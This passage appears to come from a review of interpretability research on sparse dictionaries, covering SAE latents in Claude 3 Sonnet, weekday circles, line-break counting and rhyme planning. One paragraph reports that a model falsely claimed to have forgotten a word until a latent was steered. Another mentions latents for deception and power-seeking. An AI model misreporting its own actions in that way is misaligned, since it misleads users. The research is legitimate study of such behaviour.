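Other researchers soon confirmed the general result. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and could interpret a significant fraction of its latents, including one for words in title case. His replication supports the method but doesn't test the claim about readable base64. In parallel work, Cunningham and colleagues found latents active only on full stops, on the word "the" or on line breaks.

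### Browsing and searching in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million. A person reading one per minute without a break would need 23 years to read them all.

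The researchers therefore found latents in two ways, which are easy to confuse in the published results. Sometimes they browsed, taking latents more or less as they came or moving from one to its neighbours. More often they searched, starting with a concept and looking for a latent to match. What they called their "primary strategy" was to use targeted prompts. They gave the model a text about the concept and inspected the most active latents, often discarding any that were also active on unrelated text. Because a search starts with a known concept, only the details of that concept can be a surprise.

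The researchers found the latent for errors in code by searching. They gave the model a short Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", and one latent was active almost continuously on the mistake. It also responded to the misspelling in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence. Division by zero and invalid inputs activated it too, as did dataset examples of code that added text to numbers and programs that exited with an error. When the researchers raised the latent to three times its maximum on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

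These tests are much more thorough than the one for readable base64. It is still unsurprising that the model represents bugs, since predicting the output of programs requires telling working code from broken code. One unexpected detail is that a single latent covers errors ranging from misspelled variables to division by zero. The researchers suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

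The search for unsafe code relied even more on prior knowledge. The researchers took a small set of programs labelled secure or vulnerable and fitted a linear classifier to the latents' activity to find which latents separated the two groups. This classifier was a probe with latents as inputs, and an ordinary probe could have used the same labels. Raising the latent they found made the model write a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. The finding was expected, as were the latents for deception, flattery and power-seeking, whose existence the researchers say should not be "particularly surprising".

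The other inputs that activated these latents were more informative. Although the dictionaries had been trained only on text, the unsafe-code latent responded to pictures of people bypassing security measures, and a latent for software backdoors responded to pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Researchers had previously found neurons in vision models that respond to one idea in several forms, so the general phenomenon was known, but these particular links count as unexpected.

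The latents that the researchers report finding by browsing are not very surprising. Many stood for famous people, such as Margaret Thatcher and Amelia Earhart, or for countries, such as Rwanda and Iceland. Earlier work on vision models had found neurons for people and regions, so these were expected. Others tracked an item's position in a list regardless of its content, but did not activate on the first line, probably because the text so far did not show that it was a list. This might count as an unexpected detail, although any model that continues numbered lists needs something similar.

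The researchers' preferred example of a surprise combined the two methods. To study deception, they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. They then read through the latents active just before the reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They say they might not have predicted that this latent would be active there, so it was an unexpected detail. However, raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The intervention shows that the conflict latent can change the reply, but it does not show that a represented conflict caused the original falsehood.

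Templeton and colleagues also compared a few latents with simple probes computed from the difference between activations on positive and negative prompts. They could not interpret any of these probes from the texts that activated them, and steering with them mostly failed. This suggests that a dictionary can make searching easier when examples are scarce. The comparison is weak evidence about discovery, because the researchers had identified the latents before they built the probes.

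A version of the paper posted in May 2026 keeps its main claims. Its abstract acknowledges that the set of latents is incomplete and that the field lacks rigorous ways to check whether latents faithfully capture a model's computations.

### From a list to a mechanism

Researchers can establish a pattern of activation by reading a list of latents. With some care, they can also show that the pattern reflects what the model has learned as well as its input text. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the trained model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. They still found latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the others, which suggests that the richer patterns depend on training.

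Even a clear pattern in the examples that activate a latent can mislead readers about what the latent does. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Removing it mainly reduced the model's prediction of "s" as the next token. The label "apostrophes" accurately describes the examples but omits this effect.

Lists are even less helpful for finding which latents matter to an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each latent to measure how much it contributed to the answer "Sacramento". Latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers had two of the five largest effects, but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten most influential. Someone reading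 a list ordered by activation would probably have missed these intermediate steps, which the researchers had expected to find. The Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues later found evidence of the same kind of intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A concept's absence from the list is also only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have one dedicated to a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

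Neither paper reports what fraction of latents surprised the people who read them. The 4,096-latent dictionary has 3,636 latents, excluding those that were never or almost never active, and the researchers invited colleagues to a "Feature Party" to explore them. They describe a handful of surprises but don't say how many latents people read to find them. An annotator had already scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The researchers could have estimated a rate of surprise by having the annotator score surprise in a similar way, preferably against a list of expected concepts written before anyone looked at the latents.

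## Circles and other shapes found by grouping latents

Some patterns only show up when several latents are examined together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped similar latents before looking at them. In two language models they found groups in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Later papers treat this circle as the standard example of a shape in a model's activations.

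### What makes a feature two-dimensional

Most work on sparse dictionaries assumed that a model stores each property along a single direction. Engels and colleagues asked whether some properties need a plane or a larger space. Any two unrelated properties can be written as a pair of numbers, so the researchers needed a way to recognise pairs that can't be split into unrelated properties.

They call a multi-dimensional feature **f** reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts **a** and **b** that are either separable or a mixture. The parts are separable if they are statistically independent, so that p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**)p(**b**). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example. The parts form a mixture if the inputs fall into two non-overlapping sets, in one of which **b** stays at zero while **a** varies. Dog breeds might be an example, with one direction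 active for poodles and another for beagles. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into such parts.

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}), \qquad I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}) = \sum p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})\,\log\frac{p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})}{p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})}$$

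Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. On a circle it stays high under every rotation, because knowing the horizontal coordinate always limits the vertical one to two values.

For a feature in a plane, the mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\left(\frac{|u|}{u_{\mathrm{rms}}} < \epsilon\right), \qquad u = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$$

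Here **v** and c fix the line, u is proportional to a point's distance from it, and u_rms is the root mean square of u over all points. The width of the band depends on ε, which was 0.1 in their tests. Suppose the seven days are equally common and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon. The band can hold at most two corners, so the index is 2/7, or 29%. If two one-dimensional properties were equally common but never active together, the points would form a cross, and a band along one arm would hold at least half of them. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. (The first name is confusing, since a high value means that the feature is hard to separate.)

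### From similar latents to a circle

If a model stores the days on a circle, an SAE could in principle describe them with two latents that span the circle's plane, but most days would need both. The sparsity penalty instead favours a single latent pointing in each day's direction, just as it can favour a combined latent for "the" in physics texts. An SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to spread many of them around the circle. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues on points from a single circle, an SAE with two latents used both for every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point.

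Neighbouring latents on the circle point in similar directions. With one latent per day of the week, neighbours would be 51.4° apart and have a cosine similarity (the dot product of two unit vectors) of 0.62. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a similarity near zero. Grouping latents by cosine similarity should therefore put the whole circle in one cluster.

The researchers used a standard algorithm to sort about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters. The algorithm was difficult to run on the 65,536 latents of their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model, so they linked each of those latents to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

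They then ran many activations through the SAE and reconstructed them using only the latents in one cluster at a time. They plotted the reconstructed points using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. Finally, they looked for known shapes such as circles, or computed the two indices.

They inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In about 2,000 Mistral clusters they found days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. Mistral's circles also had some extra points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component tracks how strongly the cluster is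 active, so the full shape is more like a cone.

The researchers found only five circles in about 2,500 clusters, and they say they do not know why they found so few. Most multi-dimensional features might need more than two dimensions, for example, or such features may be rare.

They also ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the separability index multiplied by (1 − the mixture index). The clusters for days of the week, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. Under another way of combining the indices, they came 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices therefore favour the circles, although the researchers had already found these by eye. Eight clusters ranked above the days-of-the-week cluster on the first ranking, and the paper offers no clear interpretation of them. If the procedure found a shape nobody had thought of, it may well be among these eight.

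### Weekday sums on a circle

A circle is a convenient place to add days. If Monday is day 0, day α sits at the point

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Adding β days rotates this point by β sevenths of a turn:

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha+\beta) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi & -\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{circle}(\alpha), \qquad \phi = \frac{2\pi\beta}{7}$$

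Friday is day 4, at 205.7°. Five more days add 257.1°, making 462.9°. That is the same point on the circle as 102.9°, which is day 2, Wednesday, so the week starts again without an extra step.

Researchers already knew that small networks could use circles in this way. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, represented the numbers as points on a circle if they generalised. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network uses the circle to add.

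Engels and colleagues tested large language models with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 of the same questions correctly. Neither model could solve the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic. GPT-2 had the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about what random guessing would give.

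To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circles, the researchers intervened on the activations at the day or month word. For most of these tests, they ran PCA on activations from the task prompts, kept five components and fitted a probe whose two outputs were coordinates on the circle, rather than using the SAE. They then moved the point to another day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day or month. When they put the point at other distances from the centre of Mistral's weekday circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

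They also repeated the weekday test in the plane the dictionary had found at layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities, where a more negative number means a larger shift towards the new answer. The dictionary's plane scored −2.01, against −2.58 for a PCA probe fitted to the same layer. But when they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the dictionary's plane scored −2.32 and the PCA probe scored 0.029, which is almost no effect. The dictionary may have found a more robust version of the circle, though this is one comparison on one task.

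These interventions show that the models can read the day from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activations from "6+8=" into prompts about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched in the other direction, it tended to answer "14". The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. A rotation around a circle of months would have merged them.

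Feucht and colleagues found the circles at the words for days and months. At the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had started to emerge at layer 18. They tested only one model, so Mistral 7B may still use rotation. They used patching, probes and individual neurons, not a sparse dictionary.

### Could anyone have found the circles?

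Circular structure had already been found in a real language model, as well as in the work on modular addition. In 2023, Adam Yedidia reported in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle when viewed from one end. Bricken and colleagues had also speculated that some features might form curves or surfaces. Two of the five researchers behind the weekday circles, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, had worked on the 2022 study of modular addition. They were looking for shapes, and circles were the obvious candidates.

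Even so, none of the earlier work that Engels and colleagues discuss had proposed that a general language model puts weekdays on a circle. Finding this familiar shape there was an unexpected detail.

The circle is also easy to find without a dictionary. Engels and colleagues' own PCA plots of the task prompts show circles in the top two components at many layers. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged activations for each weekday over simple sentences in three models. The shortest loop through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. They knew the answer in advance, but that matters less than usual here, because anyone who plotted the seven words would probably notice the circle. The dictionary's contribution was to pick out weekdays and months as words worth plotting.

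A follow-up, *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, reproduced the weekday result by applying PCA to the directions of latents that were active on the names of days. In its analysis of years, it also found a direction that put people and events in historical order. This direction was not a principal component, so PCA might miss such structure.

The circles can even be predicted from word counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Such models approximately store the strongest patterns in a table with the entries

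$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. Suppose that for months this depends only on how far apart they are, so that January goes with March as often as June goes with August. Each row of the month table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. If we number the months m from 0 to 11, their vectors are

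$$\mathbf{w}_m = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\ldots\right)$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The later ones add ripples, which are smaller if the association between months falls off exponentially with the time between them, as it roughly does in real text. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. In embeddings of moderate size, the circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain that many other words also vary in use with the time of year, and these still carry the pattern.

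The standard tools for making word embeddings date from 2013, so someone could have found these circles a decade earlier by plotting twelve vectors. The explanation shows that a circle can arise from patterns in text without helping the model calculate, which fits GPT-2's failure at the sums. But it came two years after Engels and colleagues' paper, so it is not evidence that people expected the result in 2024.

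The claim that the weekday circle represents continuous time has held up less well. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours. The circle therefore looks more like seven separate points than a continuous representation of time.

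### Counting characters to the end of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, began with a behaviour that other researchers had already noticed. Emails, court rulings and other texts often have a fixed line width, and language models learn to predict where the lines break. This requires counting characters, but models receive only tokens. In the paper's main example, the lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break.

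The team first tried to explain this with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether they needed a dictionary, but made little progress. They had not thought to separate the number of characters so far from the width of the line, and did not expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They also began by probing for a quantity along a single direction.

They then computed an attribution graph, in which latents for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one fed into latents for the distance to the limit. These were also confusing at first, because dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them did not show how they differed. The team therefore wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured each latent's average activity at each character count. Ten latents in a dictionary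 of 10 million tracked the count, each over its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65.

The overlapping ranges suggested a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisted curve, with just six dimensions capturing 95% of the variance. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely.

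Probes worked well once the team knew what to look for. A simple linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 out of a possible 1 but did not reveal the curve, which appeared only with a set of 150 probes, one for each count. These probes also helped explain an attention head found in the attribution graph. The head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. As a result, the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the text nears the limit. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so several heads do this with different offsets.

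Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also noticed that some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. As they expected, inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the line break, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect. This is a strong test because the string played no part in making the original graph.

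The character count and line width were expected, because anyone who wrote down the steps of the task would have listed them. The curve was also expected, because Yedidia's helix had already shown that positions can lie on one. The rotation inside the attention heads and the heads' staggered offsets were unexpected, and they are more substantial surprises than the weekday circles.

The failed first attempt is unusually useful evidence because the team tried other methods before knowing the answer. However, they do not say how long they tried, and a group that specialises in dictionaries may not have been the best one to test the alternatives. Someone who planned the probes from a list of the task's steps might have done better. Still, the case for needing a dictionary is much stronger here than for the circles, which could have been found by plotting seven words.

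Others have since found similar curves, already knowing what to look for. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks, the curve emerges just as the predictions become accurate. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares latents that track position with their automatic descriptions and finds that some of the descriptions fail. A researcher who relied on those descriptions could have overlooked the right latents even if the dictionary contained them.

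## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To write a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that both rhymes and makes sense. It could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then look for a suitable last word, which Lindsey and colleagues call improvisation, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it, which they call planning. The researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, because language models learn by predicting one token at a time, but their attribution graph suggested that it planned.

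### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the network, they found that an important group of latents was active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second one. If the model had been improvising, latents for the rhyme and the meaning should have combined just before the last word.

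The graph begins at "it", the end of the first line. Latents active there activate others for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et", which activate latents for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate latents are active on the newline and feed into "say rabbit" latents at the last position before the rhyme. Other latents promote words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab". Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the newline.

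To test the graph, the researchers took each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" latents there and strengthening a "green" latent from a different poem. This changed the last word only at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" at other tokens may have had little effect because the planned-word latents were active only on the newline. It is more informative that adding "green" at other tokens didn't change the last word either.

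The planned rhyme also affected the words leading up to it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" latents promoted latents that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also let the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment, and it changed the line's structure to suit the new ending.

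The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One example they present as a success ends in "hare", so the latent may represent the animal as well as the word.

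The 70% figure measures how well the model follows a plan that researchers insert. It is less clear how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the dictionary lacked latents for the planned words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

### Earlier work on looking ahead

The idea that language models might plan ahead was already in print. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reviews the main precedents. In 2023, Pal and colleagues decoded upcoming tokens from a model's activations, although they didn't call this planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined representations that do not help to predict the very next token. Nicky Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a paragraph from a model that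 was about to start writing it. In February 2025, a month before the rabbit result, Dong and colleagues trained probes on models' activations at the prompt to predict properties of the stories the models would write, and took the probes' success as evidence of planning. Other researchers had already reported look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

Hanna and Ameisen object that decoding a future token is not enough to show planning. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict several tokens ahead, but it doesn't need to plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. On this view, the earlier work had shown that activations contain information about later text, and Lindsey and colleagues were the first to change a representation of a planned word and see both the word and the text leading up to it change.

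The rabbit result therefore settled an open question, at least for this model and some of its poems. The researchers had expected the wrong answer, which makes the result more surprising but doesn't change its grade. Two details of the mechanism were unexpected: the model keeps the candidate words at the newline, and it moves from "rabbit" to a comparison. The newline is somewhat less surprising because Pochinkov also looked for upcoming content at a break in the text.

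### Forward and backward planning

Four later studies tested the result on models with public weights. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, January 2026) split planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation at an earlier position of something it will write later. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. In the couplet, the "rabbit" latents on the newline are forward planning, and the choice of "like a" is backward planning.

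Hanna and Ameisen, whose paper followed in April, also require both stages and define each strictly. The representation must cause the model to produce a particular token or concept more than one token later, and to produce a context that suits that token or concept. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" for any capital, so "Austin" plays no part in choosing it, and there is no backward planning.

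*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) draws a different distinction. A representation is "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from representations at other positions. A position is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a poem with another rhyme redirects the ending. This second test covers only the rhyme, so a model can pass it without any backward planning.

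*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) split the original result into three claims: an intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and the newline holds a representation of the planned word. The first could also hold for a model that improvises, because an intervention just before the last word can change that word directly, so the evidence for planning comes from the other two.

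The studies also differ in the models and tools they used. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Study | Models | Main tool | What the researchers tried to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Average-difference steering | The rhyme and the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Transcoders and steering with their latents | The rhyme and how well the line leads up to it |
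| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Probes and activation patching | The rhyme |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Steering with CLT latents, and patching in one model | The rhyme |

### Is the rhyme at the newline?

Maar and colleagues used the simplest tool. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and kept 85 of each for computing steering vectors. To steer from one rhyme to another, they averaged the activations at one layer and one token over the lines with each ending, took the difference, and multiplied it by 1.5:

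$$\mathbf{s}_{1\to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2 - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_1)$$

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Adding it at the last word worked in all 23 models, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

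The last-word result is weak evidence of planning by itself, because even a model that improvises has to use the end of the first line to choose a rhyme. Changing the activations there will change the rhyme whether or not the model planned ahead. The newline is more interesting because it isn't part of the word to be rhymed.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme forward. Copying only these heads' activations from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The heads attend to both the last word and the newline. Gemma 3 27B could still plan well when the researchers cut off attention to either position alone, but not when they cut off both. These models therefore seem to store information about the rhyme at both positions. Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word in the same way, according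 to Maar and colleagues, so Claude 3.5 Haiku might also use both.

Ma and Rui reached a similar conclusion about Gemma 3 27B with different tools. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at various positions. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and probes at the newline did far better than guessing. Their advantage over probes at the next position grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

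They then patched activations between poems that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked until around layer 30, which is about where patching the newline began to work. At the best layer, patching the newline produced the other poem's rhyme at a rate of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. No other model showed a clear effect at the newline, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, even though probes could read the rhyme there. Apparently these models store the rhyme at the newline but don't use it. The rhyme may be present there because the newline attends to the last word.

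The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 at that layer. But the pattern is probably not an accident. When Ma and Rui repeated the test with average-difference steering and much more data, newline steering reached 0.85 to 0.95 across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B and stayed at noise level in the other two large models. They also traced the transfer to five attention heads, which recovered a rate of 0.57, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline.

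Jacopin looked for the newline plan in much smaller models and did not find it. In four models with publicly available cross-layer transcoders, he suppressed latents for one rhyme while injecting a latent for another. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, the intervention worked at the final token, or in one case at the token before it, and never at a newline. Random directions also had their largest effects at the final token, though these effects were much smaller. So the location of the largest effect mostly shows where the next word is easiest to influence.

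The models had nothing to plan in this test, because the line was already written except for its last word. Jacopin ran another test in which the models had to write a whole line after the newline. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the newline made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still fits the poem's rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, an injected word usually appeared at the end of the line.

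Steering had no clear effect on the rhyme by the planned measure. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of these lines merely repeated "around". Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 to zero, though this recount was not part of the registered plan.

Jacopin could have missed the plan because he chose the wrong latents, so he also patched Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line. At the following newline, he replaced one poem's full activation vector at every layer with the other's. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The newline activations differed between the two poems, so the newline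 held information about the rhyme that the model did not use, as in Ma and Rui's larger models.

### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested whether a rhyme that a model represents in advance also affects the words leading up to it. They had the model write a couplet, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked it to complete what remained. For example, if the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", they checked whether it still completed "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word ending in "-ick". All the models they tested produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When they steered the models toward a new rhyme, that rhyme came back about as often as the original had without steering.

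Steering also changed the wording before the rhyme. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight", a line it would have written as "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models as small as a billion parameters.

This seems too strong. An improvising model could keep writing until a rhyming word happened to fit, and the line would pass the completion test even though the model hadn't planned it. The steering vectors may also carry more than sound. Many common "-ight" words relate to light and darkness, so an average over lines with these words could push the model towards that subject and so make "light" or "night" a likely ending. Neither explanation rules out planning, but the completion test can't distinguish them from it.

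Hanna and Ameisen tried to measure backward planning more directly. They collected 985 first lines and found that Qwen-3 14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its transcoder graphs were closer to improvisation than to the rabbit example, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, latents that track the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme sound.

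They weakened the latents for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened latents for another rhyme. Qwen-3 14B then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which showed some forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they took the lines the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model complete them. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme from the steered line, but it was equally likely to do so from either. Larger models showed a slight trend towards backward planning, and a few couplets did have latents for a specific word that seemed to set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

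The same models did show backward planning in a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should choose "an" if the planned next word is "accountant". Only Qwen-3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". When larger models chose the wrong article, multiplying the strength of the latents for the planned word by five often corrected it. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all the other latents fixed, which suggests that the "accountant" latents work partly by activating latents for "say an".

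Maar and colleagues found similar behaviour without transcoders. In all 23 models, steering the answer from "eye" to "heart" also shifted the article from "an" towards "a". In another test, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left and started its answer with "Now there". The model would normally continue with "are 3". In their best example, steering made it produce "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never produced "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. Across all the prompts with the answer 3, however, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

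### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the word "planning". The measurements mostly fit together, although the headlines alone could suggest that planning is universal, rare or absent. For Qwen-3, the studies agree that a change at the end of the first line can change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues count this, together with changes in the intermediate words, as planning. Hanna and Ameisen accept only the forward part, the effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui describe Qwen-3 as conditioning on the word to be rhymed throughout the line, and reserve the term "planning site" for a position such as the newline.

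The studies' real disagreement is about backward planning, which they tested differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking the model to finish the second. Hanna and Ameisen left it in, so the original rhyme could still compete with the new one. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme latents also missed many of them, so their steering may have been too weak to change how the line was written. But their test comes closer to measuring whether the new wording helps the new rhyme. The evidence that these models plan backward over a whole line is weak, but it is too early to say that they don't.

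Size explains some of the rest. Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui found no effect at the newline in any Gemma 3 model below 27 billion. His negative result is consistent with theirs, and he calls it a "boundary condition rather than a refutation". But size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Ma and Rui also note that the Gemma tokenizer separates a comma from the newline after it, while the Qwen and Llama tokenizers merge the two. Tokenization can't fully explain the difference either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models use the same tokenization and showed no effect.

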